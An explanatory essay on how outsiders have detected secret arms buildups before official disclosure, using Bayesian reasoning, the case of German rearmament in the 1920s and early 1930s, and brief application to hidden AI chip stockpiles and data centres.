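# Can outside observers detect secret military or AI buildups before official disclosure?

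## What counts as detecting a secret buildup

Governments have often enlarged their armies, built weapons plants or stockpiled arms while denying it. Some were breaking a treaty, and others did not want to alarm a rival before they had finished. Diplomats, reporters, exiles and analysts who compare satellite photographs have sometimes found out without official access to the work. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, since companies and states can gather computing chips, or train and use powerful AI models, well before they tell the public.

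Anyone who would have to respond to a secret buildup has reason to care how often outsiders find out before official disclosure, how much of what they report turns out to be true, and how early they find out. An analysis of AI verification in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign-policy publication, includes among its basic questions whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

### The terms, and one Argentine example

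A secret buildup is a growth in weapons, forces, computing power or AI capability that the builder hides or denies. Argentina began one in 1978, when it started work on a uranium enrichment plant near Pilcaniyeu. Such a plant can make reactor fuel or, if its operators enrich the uranium much further, material for a bomb. Only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project, according to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of how American, British and West German intelligence judged the nuclear programmes of India and Argentina.

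Official disclosure is the builder's first public acknowledgement of the buildup. Argentina's came in November 1983, when its president announced that the plant existed.

An outside observer is anyone without authorised access to the programme, such as the nuclear affairs attaché at the US embassy. According to a former Argentine official, the attaché asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and the hosts staged a sham visit with everything camouflaged. Employees who leak are insiders, so they count as sources, and the reporter or exile group that publishes what they say is the outside observer.

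Lead time is the time between the first substantially correct public report by outsiders and official disclosure. The Pilcaniyeu plant was officially disclosed in November 1983, so if a newspaper had correctly described it in November 1981, the lead time would have been two years. The report has to be public because knowledge kept inside an agency doesn't warn anyone else. In 1985 the CIA claimed that it had known of the plant since 1981, though its earlier assessments had not mentioned it. Even if the claim is true, that knowledge doesn't add to the lead time.

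### Existence, size and purpose

A report can be right that a programme exists but badly wrong about its size or purpose. Pilcaniyeu's existence was beyond dispute after November 1983, when Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium there. Even this official disclosure left the plant's size unclear, because it produced no enriched uranium until 1986. People still argue about its purpose. Many scholars take the secrecy as a sign that Argentina wanted the bomb. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* gives more weight to the plant's layout, which was not suited to making bomb-grade uranium, and concludes that the fuel was probably meant for naval propulsion.

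Purpose is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Possession alone therefore does not show intent. Even a country's leaders may not know whether they want nuclear weapons, or how fast, as an article in Good Authority, a political science publication, points out. India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in May 1974. That October, US intelligence agencies judged it more likely than not that India would build nuclear weapons, and thought the work might already have begun. The agencies were right about India's capability, but India did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

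Observers could make the same mistake with computer chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which US officials correctly detect that China is stockpiling advanced chips but wrongly conclude that it is surging ahead in AI, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

Each of the three questions has four possible outcomes. If a buildup exists, outsiders either report it (a correct report) or fail to (a miss). If there is none, they either report one anyway (a false alarm) or say nothing (a correct silence). A report that inflates a small programme into a huge one also counts as a false alarm. Pilcaniyeu was a miss for American, British and West German assessments, at least on paper. Correct silences are by far the most common outcome but the least visible, because nobody writes about weapons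 plants that were neither built nor reported.

### Where the reports come from

Much of the work is open-source intelligence, the analysis of material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as newspapers, tenders, permits and commercial satellite images. The rest depends on people who have seen or heard something. The main kinds of source are these:

- Diplomats and military attachés live in the country and can ask to see things. Their hosts decide what they see, as at Pilcaniyeu.
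- Journalists collect what officials let slip, and can force an admission by asking about it. Amrom Katz, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recorded an instance in papers later released by the NRO, the agency that runs US spy satellites. In February 1956 the Alsop brothers, two newspaper columnists, wrote about a reconnaissance satellite. Reporters then questioned the air force secretary, and by the next day the press was carrying his confirmation that the air force was interested in one.
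- Exiles and defectors may have seen the thing itself, but they often have a cause to promote, and listeners discount them. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, took the case of Cuban refugees who said in 1962 that they had seen what looked like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst might doubt them, he suggested, mainly because shipping missiles to Cuba seemed too foolish a thing for Moscow to do.
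- Employees can reveal a programme on purpose or by accident. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list whistleblowers and unintentional leaks among the ways to check that no secret AI work is going on.
- Purchase records show what a builder has ordered. A data centre needs many specialised components besides its AI chips, so suppliers' documents could help reveal a hidden one, as Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note.
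- Satellite images have made military activity above ground much harder to conceal, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, though a builder can still dig. They also tend to come late. Katz complained in the NRO papers that a satellite has to wait for the other side to finish its work, take it outdoors and uncover it on a clear day.
- The builder's own statements include speeches, job advertisements and declarations, which are formal statements of holdings or activities made under a treaty, law or company policy. They can give a programme away: in 1958 Lockheed ran a full-page advertisement for engineers to work on the air force's reconnaissance satellite, which the air force was trying to keep secret. They can also mislead. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders assured the public that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive.

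### How much a single report is worth

One report rarely settles the matter. Evidence usually just moves a hypothesis up or down the scale of probability, as Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, put it. How far it moves depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the buildup exists than if it does not. If foreign troops are twice as likely to mass at a border when war is coming as when it isn't, then news of massing troops has a ratio of 2. The rule for using the ratio is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

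revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5% of countries in a given position are secretly building up, so the prior odds of a buildup are 1 to 19. Suppose also that outsiders report a buildup 60% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is none. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation requires some starting estimate.) The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12, so a report changes the odds to 12 to 19 and raises the chance of a buildup from 5% to about 39%.

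Many people find that figure surprisingly low for such a good source. It is easier to see why with 2,000 imaginary countries:

| | Outsiders report a buildup | Outsiders report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Buildup exists (100 countries) | 60 correct reports | 40 misses |
| No buildup (1,900 countries) | 95 false alarms | 1,805 correct silences |

Only 60 of the 155 reports are true. False alarms are rare for any one country, but so many countries have no secret buildup that false alarms outnumber real finds. The absence of a report is weak evidence against a buildup, lowering the chance of one from 5% to about 2%.

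The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If outsiders raised false alarms 20% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio would drop to 3, and the chance of a real buildup after one report would be only 14% instead of 39%. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 5% but outsiders caught 90% of real buildups instead of 60%, that chance would rise from 39% to just 49%.

Suppose a second, independent report appears. The odds go up by another factor of 12, to 144 to 19, and the chance of a real buildup reaches about 88%. But if the second report merely copies the first, it would have appeared whether or not the first was true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 39%. Five newspapers quoting the same exile therefore count as one report. A second source of a different kind is stronger evidence, which is why the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center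 Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on data centre lists, whose accuracy varies.

Pieces of evidence can depend on each other in less obvious ways. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. An analyst at the time would already have concluded from the threats that the big power was either about to invade or bluffing hard. A hard bluff would also involve moving troops, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the troop movement hardly changes the odds, even though it seems decisive in hindsight after an invasion.

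Katz argued that the Soviet Union could hide 500 missiles inside ordinary factory buildings. His listeners replied that with so many sites, at least one was bound to be discovered. If each site independently has a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that all 500 stay hidden is indeed below 1%. But Katz answered in the NRO papers that the sites are not independent, because a builder who has learned to hide one missile well has largely learned to hide the rest.

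### The buildups nobody found

Katz later became head of verification at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*, a newspaper article by Robert Moss (1979), quotes his best-known remark on the subject: "we have never found anything that the Russians have successfully hidden". The remark describes a real obstacle to learning from history. A buildup enters the record only if somebody found it, the builder disclosed it, or a war or an opened archive later revealed it. If outsiders caught six of eight known buildups, their detection rate would appear to be 75%. If another twelve took place and remain unknown, the true rate is 30%, but the record would still show 75%.

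Large weapons caches can stay hidden for years. In 1962 a Soviet official told Katz that the Soviets had found a German cache of bombs and shells at Kursk the year before. Katz believed it held thousands of tons. It had gone undiscovered for at least 17 years, even though the Germans had hidden it on foreign soil.

Past detections may also overstate how good observers are at finding hidden buildups. Writing in about 1970, Katz argued in the NRO papers that US intelligence owed much of its success to the Soviet Union's wish to be seen, since a missile deters only if the other side knows about it. Soviet parades displayed the weapons but didn't reveal how many there were, and American intelligence leaks supplied the numbers more credibly than Moscow could have. Katz granted that the Soviets had not made the work easy, but he argued that success against an opponent with a reason to be seen is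 little evidence of success against one with a reason to hide.

In 1961 Katz proposed a remedy he called Hiders and Finders. One team, perhaps from the US Army, would secretly build missile sites somewhere within a quarter of a million square miles of the United States, and an air force team would look for them. Because the organisers would know how many sites there were, they could count how many the air force team missed. Katz briefed about a hundred audiences on the idea, but nine years after he proposed it, nobody had run the exercise.

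Scholars and journalists create the opposite distortion by dwelling on spectacular failures such as Pearl Harbor, which makes intelligence look worse than it is. According to a count in Good Authority, British and US estimates of nuclear proliferation were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong half the time. These figures cover government agencies, which have means that most outsiders lack. An observer can also have a high accuracy rate and still miss many buildups. In the example above, one who never reported anything would be right 95% of the time and would miss every buildup.

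Physical equipment partly avoids this problem because someone may know how much of it factories have made, whereas a new algorithm or an unreleased model has no production figure to check against. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That sets a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though it does not show that one exists.

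The eight cases that follow deliberately mix successes, partial successes and false alarms, so they cannot yield a detection rate. They range from hardware to software: Germany's forbidden forces after the First World War, the German air force of the 1930s, Soviet biological weapons, the claims about Iran and Iraq in 2002, China's missile silo fields, AI chips and data centres, military AI software, and the models that AI companies use before release. For the older cases, archives and inspections allow a fairly firm check on what outsiders said at the time. For the AI cases, the builders still hold much of the evidence needed for such a check, so the verdicts are provisional.

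## Germany's forbidden forces, 1919 to 1932

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, limited the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It banned conscription, tanks, heavy artillery, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. It also abolished the Great General Staff, the corps of officers who had planned Germany's wars. Enlisted men had to serve for twelve years and officers for twenty-five, so that the army could not build a reserve by training new recruits every year and sending them home. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts how the army, known as the Reichswehr, worked from the start to delay or evade these terms. It re-established the general staff almost at once under the name Truppenamt, or Troops Office.

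Few cases allow such a good check on what outsiders reported. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany for seven years, British officers kept watching after the inspectors left, and the Allies captured German files at the end of the Second World War. The files have gaps, however. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, warn that no precise figures exist for illegal training or weapons manufacture, and concede that treaty violators may not write documents for historians to find.

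### How the inspectors worked

The Allies sent three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, navy and air clauses. The Military Control Commission stayed the longest. Its members could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. Germany had to pay for the commissions, and the military one alone cost nearly 22 million gold marks, according to the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*. The inspectors don't count as outside observers because they had a legal right of access, but their findings are useful for judging how accurate outside observers were.

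Germany first had to list its depots, stocks and arms factories. Allied inspectors then checked the lists on the spot, took delivery of the surplus and supervised the Germans as they destroyed it. About 400 officers did this work with some 1,000 support staff. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, puts the total at 33,381 inspections in 39 and a half months, or nearly 28 a day. The inspectors also paid informers who led them to hidden stores up to 2.5% of the stores' value, with a ceiling of 10,000 marks, from funds that the German government had to advance.

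Much of the disarmament was real. By the spring of 1922, Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft, according to a New York Times count that Tanner reproduces.

Much equipment was dual-use. General Francis Bingham, who led the armaments inspectors, reported that the machinery for making sporting and military rifles was practically the same. Nitrogen compounds could go into fertiliser or gunpowder. The German liaison officers, whose job was to help the inspectors, often hindered them. Sometimes they failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. Burns and Urquidi record that the naval commission complained in January 1921 of "continuous and increasing obstruction". At one plant in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles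 at Ingolstadt and Passau in late 1922, though Bingham considered these incidents exceptions and thought the work as a whole had gone smoothly.

### The findings of 1925 and the withdrawal

In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Germany responded by refusing to deal with French or Belgian inspectors, and inspection almost stopped for nearly two years. When it resumed, the Allies insisted on an inspection of the whole country, which ran from September 1924 to January 1925.

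The preliminary results came out on 5 January 1925. Burns and Urquidi list six continuing violations: Germany had re-formed the general staff under another name, was training short-term recruits, had left many arms factories unconverted, had not surrendered all its surplus weapons, had left the police with a military character, and had not passed the required laws. A fuller Allied note followed on 5 June, with thirteen violations and several dozen specific charges. The Allies wrote that together these gave Germany the means to rebuild a mass army based on the idea of "a nation in arms".

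Tanner reports that the same inspection found Germany in compliance with 95% of the terms. The two findings are compatible because the violations included the general staff and the short-term recruits, which Germany would need if it wanted to expand its army later.

The Allies nevertheless ended the inspections before every issue on the list was resolved. Relations had improved after the Locarno Pact of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western borders, and Britain was impatient to bring the inspectors home. On 24 November 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that some points were still outstanding, according to Hansard (1926), the official record of debates. On 11 December the governments announced that the commission would leave, and it left on 31 January 1927. The two sides settled one remaining dispute the next day, agreeing that Germany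 would demolish 28 of the fortifications it had been modernising in the east. The Allies had wanted 88 demolished, and Germany had offered 20.

The League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, inherited the right to investigate but never carried out an inspection. The commission's final report stayed unpublished until 1933, when parts of it came out, so newspaper readers in the late 1920s could not compare it with what journalists were telling them.

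### Munitions from Russia

On 3 December 1926, eight days before the Allies announced the withdrawal, the Manchester Guardian ran an article by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, headlined "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany". According to Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), an extract from a history by Frank McDonough, Voigt described an agreement between the aircraft maker Junkers and the Soviet government to build factories for military aircraft. Tanner traces the leak to the German Social Democrats and says the charge was that warplanes, bombs and poison gas were being made in the Soviet Union and brought to Germany.

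Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat who had headed the German government in 1919, raised the charges in the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 16 December. *December 1926*, a chronology of the Weimar Republic, notes that he also accused the army's leaders of illegally evading the limit of 100,000 men. *German Politics*, a press cable sent from Berlin that day, reports that other deputies shouted "knave" and "traitor" and that the Nationalists all walked out.

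The chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, declined to answer. He said that the details concerned past events and that Scheidemann had made them public before the government had time to investigate, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Crisis in Reichstag* (1926). The government lost a vote of no confidence the next day and resigned. Around this time it admitted that Junkers' work in Russia had once had official backing, but said the relationship had ended long ago.

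The Communists, who had their own reasons to protect Moscow, denied everything. A second *German Politics* cable reported that one of them, Wilhelm Pieck, told the Prussian parliament that the Reichswehr had received its munitions from Sweden and Finland, not Russia. He thereby conceded that the army was receiving munitions from abroad, which the treaty also banned.

Voigt and Scheidemann were right that the programme existed. Burns and Urquidi found that Junkers had signed a preliminary contract with a secret army office on 15 March 1922. Speidel (1953), in a German account of the Reichswehr's work with the Red Army, confirms that the two sides set up a front company with offices in Berlin and Moscow, partly to obtain artillery shells that Germany could not make at home. In 1928 the Social Democrat Franz Künstler published more of the correspondence along with its code, in which Junkers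 was "the firm N.N." and aeroplanes were "cases". According to *Germany and Soviet*, the Berlin correspondent of The Times wrote that these papers, if genuine, confirmed a story that had been circulating but "never clearly established".

Observers were less accurate about the size of the buildup. Scheidemann spoke of secret arming on a "colossal scale", but according to Koch and colleagues, most of the German factory projects in Russia failed because of Soviet economic difficulties. The training grounds mattered more than the factories. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk, and in the late 1920s the German and Soviet armies opened a school for tank warfare at Kazan.

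The Russian affair also shows the limits of inspection, since the inspectors could visit any point in Germany but the factories were in Russia. A party with informants and a reporter with documents could get information that the inspectors could not. Burns and Urquidi's conclusion that no important evasion escaped the control commissions seems too generous, because by their own account the Allies did not know about the early dealings with Moscow, which the public learned of only in 1926.

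### The Lohmann affair

The next disclosure began with Phoebus, a film company that had received money from the navy's secret funds. Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the navy's sea transport department, had managed these funds since early 1923. They came from the illegal sale of ships and submarines that Germany should have scrapped, and from money that the cabinet had set aside during the Ruhr crisis without telling parliament. Lohmann spent them on submarine designs, which a front office in The Hague helped to develop, and on fast motorboats, seaplane pilots and several aircraft makers. He also invested in property, a bacon company and Phoebus, which by 1927 was the third-largest film producer in Germany. He hoped that Phoebus would earn a return and that its foreign offices would provide cover for agents.

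When the film company Phoebus ran short of cash, Lohmann obtained a state-guaranteed bank loan for it. Officials would sign the guarantee only if Phoebus's parent firm also guaranteed the loan and was liable first. Lohmann persuaded the parent firm by privately assuring it that it would never have to pay. He later signed further guarantees himself.

Kurt Wenkel, who covered business for the newspaper Berliner Tageblatt, had been wondering how a company as shaky as Phoebus could put off its collapse for so long. By July 1927 he suspected outside help, and a former employee told him about the navy's money. He published the details on 8 and 9 August.

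Wenkel was right that the secret money existed and roughly right about where it came from, but he probably did not know what the rest of it was for. The government threatened prosecution for treason to get his articles withdrawn, and it presented the affair as the folly of a subordinate official. Ernst Schneller, a Communist deputy, asked precise questions about secret arms in the Reichstag and got no answers. In April 1928 he published an article with both corruption and secret armaments in its title.

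The defence minister, Otto Gessler, lost his job over the scandal in January 1928, and the chief of the navy lost his that September. Parliament voted 26 million marks to cover the losses. The navy retired Lohmann on a reduced pension, but nobody prosecuted him, since a trial might have exposed the programme. The secret work grew, and government auditors now secretly checked its accounts. Lufthansa, the state airline, took over the seaplane unit that Lohmann had paid for.

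### An article, and a trial that confirmed it

The next disclosure also involved that seaplane unit. On 12 March 1929, Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer who wrote about aviation for the small left-wing weekly Die Weltbühne, published an article there under the pseudonym Heinz Jäger. Its title translates roughly as "Windy Business in German Aviation". Most of its five and a half pages dealt with general questions about the industry. The last page and a half described how the Reichswehr was working with Lufthansa at a special flight centre on the coast, and with a research institute at an airfield near Berlin that had its own secret military department. This suggested that Germany was building an air force.

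The government risked further leaks if it ignored or denied the article, but prosecuting would effectively admit that the article was true. The defence ministry wanted a trial, while the foreign ministry, which had a disarmament conference coming up, asked whether the information had been secret at all. Prosecutors opened an investigation in August 1929 and did not bring charges until March 1931.

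The court heard the case behind closed doors on 17 and 19 November 1931. Two witnesses, one each from the defence and transport ministries, testified that what Kreiser had written was true and that he should have kept it secret. The judges refused to hear any of the 19 defence witnesses, including those meant to prove that foreign governments had known about the activities for years. In their view, it made no difference who else already knew. On 23 November they sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days and was in a concentration camp by the time he received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935.

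Readers in 1931 could draw the conclusion from the verdict even though they could not hear the testimony. The New York Evening Post predicted that Germany's critics would cite the court more often than the article.

### How early the warnings came

The open announcements came in 1935. Germany renounced the air clauses on 9 March and brought back conscription on 16 March, with an army more than three times the legal size. On 18 June it signed a naval agreement with Britain that in effect cancelled the naval clauses. Measured against those dates, the lead times look like this:

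| Public report | Date | Open announcement | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voigt on military aircraft factories in Russia | 3 December 1926 | Air force, March 1935 | 8 years 3 months |
| Scheidemann on the evasion of the army limit | 16 December 1926 | Conscription, March 1935 | 8 years 3 months |
| Schneller on secret arms behind the Lohmann affair | April 1928 | Naval agreement, June 1935 | 7 years 2 months |
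| Kreiser on the secret air force | 12 March 1929 | Air force, March 1935 | just under 6 years |

For the air force, the relevant figure is Voigt's eight years, because Kreiser added detail to a story that was already public. Wenkel's articles would give seven years and ten months for the navy, but he had found the money and had not established what it was for.

These lead times are very long, but they somewhat overstate what the reporters found, because most of what Hitler announced in 1935 did not exist in the 1920s. Voigt and Kreiser had found preparations for an air force that came later. The figures also depend on what counts as official disclosure. If the government's admission about Junkers counts, Voigt's lead time on the aircraft factories shrinks to almost nothing. If the 1931 verdict counts, Kreiser's falls to two years and eight months.

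### Telling good reports from bad

Newspapers in 1920 and 1926 also carried false stories of huge secret armies. The New Zealand editorial *German Disarmament* (January 1927) mentioned the "many alarmist stories" about Germany and took Voigt's report more seriously because the Manchester Guardian was not usually alarmist. A newspaper's reputation is a reasonable first test of a report, but readers could have used better ones.

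Germany's secret army was easy to overestimate because the country had so many civil guards, veterans' leagues and nationalist associations after the war, many of them armed. In 1920 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, spoke of collecting a million rifles from the security police and civil guards alone. Ten years later General George Milne, the head of the British army, reported that patriotic associations could supply some two million partly trained men. Yet the British military attaché in Berlin estimated that the German army itself had trained only about 7,000 men beyond the legal limit in 1929, as Burns and Urquidi record. An observer who counted every association member as a soldier would have identified the right organisations but overestimated the size of the army hundreds of times over. Tanner argues that even if Germany had called up everyone it had trained illegally,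 its forces would not have matched France's standing army, and they had no heavy weapons.

The good reports named things that somebody could check. Voigt named a firm and described an agreement, Wenkel worked from a company's finances, and Kreiser named an airline and an airfield. A claim about half a million hidden soldiers gives nothing similar to check, although that many men would have needed barracks, food and pay, and people living nearby could have noticed them. The disclosures also dealt mostly with equipment, money and organisation, which a small group can hide for a while.

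If Tanner is right that the Social Democrats leaked the story to Voigt, then Scheidemann's speech thirteen days later largely repeated the same evidence and should have persuaded a careful reader much less than the uproar suggested. The party was also trying to bring down the government, but it seems to have been well informed. *Russia and the Reichswehr*, a hostile article in the far-left press, reports that the metalworkers' newspaper complained only that the speech had not come a few years earlier. Wenkel's evidence came from a bankrupt company and a former employee, so it was much closer to being independent.

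The official replies were also evidence. Marx did not say that Scheidemann was wrong. The government threatened Wenkel's newspaper with a treason charge and prosecuted Kreiser for betraying secrets, which suggests that there were secrets to betray. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government brings such a charge after one in ten true reports and one in a hundred false ones. A prosecution would then have a likelihood ratio of 10, almost as strong as the outsiders' report in the first section's example. But this evidence is slow to arrive. The verdict on Kreiser came more than two and a half years after he published.

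By 1926 there was little doubt that Germany was committing violations, since the Allies had listed thirteen in 1925. Readers needed the press to tell them how large the violations were and what they were for, and press reports were weakest on size.

### Why detection changed little

Eight days after Voigt's article appeared, the Allies announced that they were withdrawing their inspectors, and Scheidemann's speech did not make them reconsider. According to *German Political Crisis*, a report from Berlin that month said it was "generally recognised that attempts at secret arming must in future fail", a forecast that proved badly wrong.

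The Allied governments had plenty of information. After 1927 their officers kept finding violations, often in public material. A committee under the French marshal Ferdinand Foch noticed in the German press that seaplanes had taken part in naval exercises in September 1928. It also found military aircraft openly advertised for sale in the catalogue of Rohrbach, an aircraft maker that Lohmann had subsidised. Milne's report of January 1930 covered eight types of violation, including a section labelled "Generalstab" (general staff) in the defence ministry's telephone directory. The British attaché reported in 1931 that the army was issuing "dummy" anti-tank guns with a wooden barrel on a real steel carriage.

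Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made the general argument thirty years later in "After Detection, What?" He complained that arms control experts worried a great deal about how to detect violations and too little about what would follow. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) quotes his central claim: "What counts are the political and military consequences of a violation". The prospect of being caught will not stop a government that expects to discourage, evade or put up with the reaction. Iklé's related study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), divides the possible consequences into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military steps to restore the balance that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring that balance.

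Germany in the 1920s fits the argument well. World opinion was divided, and many people in Britain had come to think the treaty too harsh. The political response was weak because the Allies could not agree on how to interpret what they saw. In 1920 Foch wanted an Allied text to accuse Germany of "bad faith". Lloyd George, who thought Germany was willing to disarm but struggling to do it, had the words changed to "lack of goodwill". France had less reason to restore the balance after any single violation, because it had never reduced its army on the strength of German promises. According to Tanner, the German government calculated that the Allies would soften the terms if it delayed for long enough.

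The strongest support for Iklé comes from the times when the Allies attached consequences to violations. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr. By August Germany had cut its army to 100,000 men, destroyed the weapons on the Allied list, and abolished conscription. In January 1925 the Allies refused to evacuate the area around Cologne on schedule because of violations they had just found, and that October the arms maker Krupp finally began to demolish its great gun works. The actual occupation of the Ruhr, which was about reparations, was less useful than the threat had been, because it stopped inspections for nearly two years.

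Burns and Urquidi found no sign that Germany's secret work sped up between the inspectors' departure and Hitler's coming to power in 1933. It should have if fear of the consequences had been the main thing holding Germany back. The presence of Allied troops in part of the Rhineland until 1930 may partly explain this. Another possible reason is that the army wanted plans, prototypes and trained specialists more than it wanted numbers, and was already getting them.

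One can also defend the decision to do nothing. Milne did not think the Reichswehr of 1930 threatened the peace of Europe, and Burns and Urquidi agree that the violations added little to its strength at the time. Koch and colleagues put more weight on what came afterwards, since the pilots, tank designs and submarine plans gave Hitler a foundation to build on. Five years before the announcements, Milne had also correctly identified the programme's purpose. He wrote that the Germans were evading the treaty to prepare for a large expansion at some later date, "when the political situation may permit it".

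By then there was hardly anyone to complain to. When Foch's committee sent its findings to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that oversaw the treaty, the British member refused to join any protest, arguing that German disarmament was now the League's business. The conference was so divided over whether it still had any authority that the Allies dissolved it in 1931.

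## The German air force, 1933 to 1936

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and inherited very little air power. In 1931 the German army had 70 aircraft: 29 reconnaissance planes, 15 fighters and 26 night bombers, according to Burns and Urquidi. The pilots and designers from the secret work of the 1920s were more valuable than the aircraft. Voigt and Kreiser had already reported that Germany was preparing an air force, so outside observers still had to find out how fast it was growing and what Hitler wanted it for.

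The German air force worried Britain more than anything the German army was doing, because many British politicians and officers thought that nothing could stop a bomber. On 28 November 1934, Winston Churchill, then a Conservative member of parliament without a government post, told the House of Commons that a week or ten days of intensive bombing would kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people in London and drive three or four million into the countryside (Hansard, 1934).

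### What the attachés and informants reported

Group Captain Herring, the British air attaché in Berlin, could learn about Germany's secret air programme through ordinary conversation. On 10 June 1933 Bolle, an official of the new German Air Ministry, told him that it was useless to try to keep the programme secret. Bolle also admitted that one manufacturer, Arado, had never built anything but high-powered single-seaters. He retracted his statements after Britain protested. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1967) recounts that Herring believed the German government had staged the interview to see how Britain would react to open rearmament. On another occasion Herring pointed out two new express mail planes to the wife of a German aviation official, and she took them for the new single-seat fighters.

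At the start of 1933, the British Air Ministry thought Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use. By February 1934, the Foreign Office was using a figure of 338, including 62 still under construction. Aviation spending in the published German budget also rose, from 43 million marks in 1932–33 to 78 million the next year and 210 million the year after. The German government said the last increase was for airlines and protecting civilians against air raids.

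Sir Robert Vansittart, the permanent head of the Foreign Office, also had private informants in Germany. One of them worked in the German Air Ministry and gave him its spending estimates and construction details. Vansittart later wrote that his informants would not have worked for a foreign intelligence service, but hoped he could rouse his government in time to prevent a war.

These reports were secret, so they give no lead time, but a speech by the French deputy Georges Mandel does. On 10 November 1933, sixteen months before Germany acknowledged its air force, Mandel read the French parliament a long list of German violations. He said that all eighteen aircraft factories left from the First World War were running at full speed. The speech was so detailed that the British military attaché in Paris assumed Mandel had official sources, but Burns and Urquidi found that he had none. When the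 attaché went through the speech with French staff officers, they confirmed most of it. The factories were working again and preparing for mass production, though not at full speed. The officers rejected Mandel's claim that Germany could mobilise 45 army divisions within five days, and thought 21 was more accurate.

Other public reports were much less accurate. French officials and Lord Rothermere's newspapers, including the Daily Mail, repeated the claim that German factories could soon build 2,500 aircraft a month. That figure was based on Germany's production of much simpler aircraft in the First World War. Actual production averaged 31 a month in 1933 and 164 in 1934, and had only just reached 700 when war broke out in 1939.

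Estimates of how many civil aircraft could become bombers varied almost as widely. The Air Ministry put the number at about 250 in early 1934. Captain Guest, a member of parliament, put it at 1,099 that March and 1,800 in July. The Rothermere papers gave a figure of about 2,400, a third more than the Air Ministry's count of all licensed aircraft in Germany.

### How the figures reached Churchill

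Ralph Wigram ran the Foreign Office department that dealt with Germany. During 1934 he briefed journalists on the more disturbing reports, and he became one of Churchill's best sources. Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Airpower* lists a letter he sent Churchill on 3 May 1935, in the middle of the dispute over Hitler's claims. Vansittart also leaked information, and Purves quotes him as saying that he naturally told Churchill whatever he knew, since a man of such influence ought to be properly informed.

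Desmond Morton headed the Industrial Intelligence Centre, a government office that studied foreign war industries. Several of his letters restrained Churchill's alarm, though people usually remember him for feeding it. In 1934 Rothermere was claiming that Germany would have 20,000 aircraft by the end of 1935. Morton advised Churchill that 500 was more accurate, according to the International Churchill Society's *Death of the 9th Duke of Marlborough* (2015). On 22 November 1934, six days before the Commons debate, he passed on the French air minister's figure of 1,100 and gave his own as 1,000, according to a catalogue entry at the Churchill Archives Centre. In April 1935 some correspondents pointed out to Churchill that Germany was using far more aluminium. Morton replied, in a letter also at the Churchill Archives Centre, that aircraft did not account for all of the increase and that nobody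 could use it to work out how many had been built.

The leaks gave Churchill better information than most members of parliament had, but they also made the evidence seem to come from more sources than it did, since Wigram could have supplied the information for both a Churchill speech and a newspaper story. The French figures were probably a better check.

### Two ways of counting an air force

Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "first-line strength". The British Air Ministry counted only aircraft in squadrons at operational airfields with reserves of at least 200%, or two spare aircraft for each one in a squadron. It excluded aircraft in training units. An air force's total number of aircraft was therefore several times its first-line strength.

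In the debate of 28 November 1934, Churchill said that the German air force was rapidly approaching equality with Britain's. If both countries kept to their programmes, he said, it would be at least as strong as Britain's within a year, nearly 50% stronger by the end of 1936 and nearly double in 1937. He had sent these points in advance to Stanley Baldwin, the Lord President of the Council, who answered for the government.

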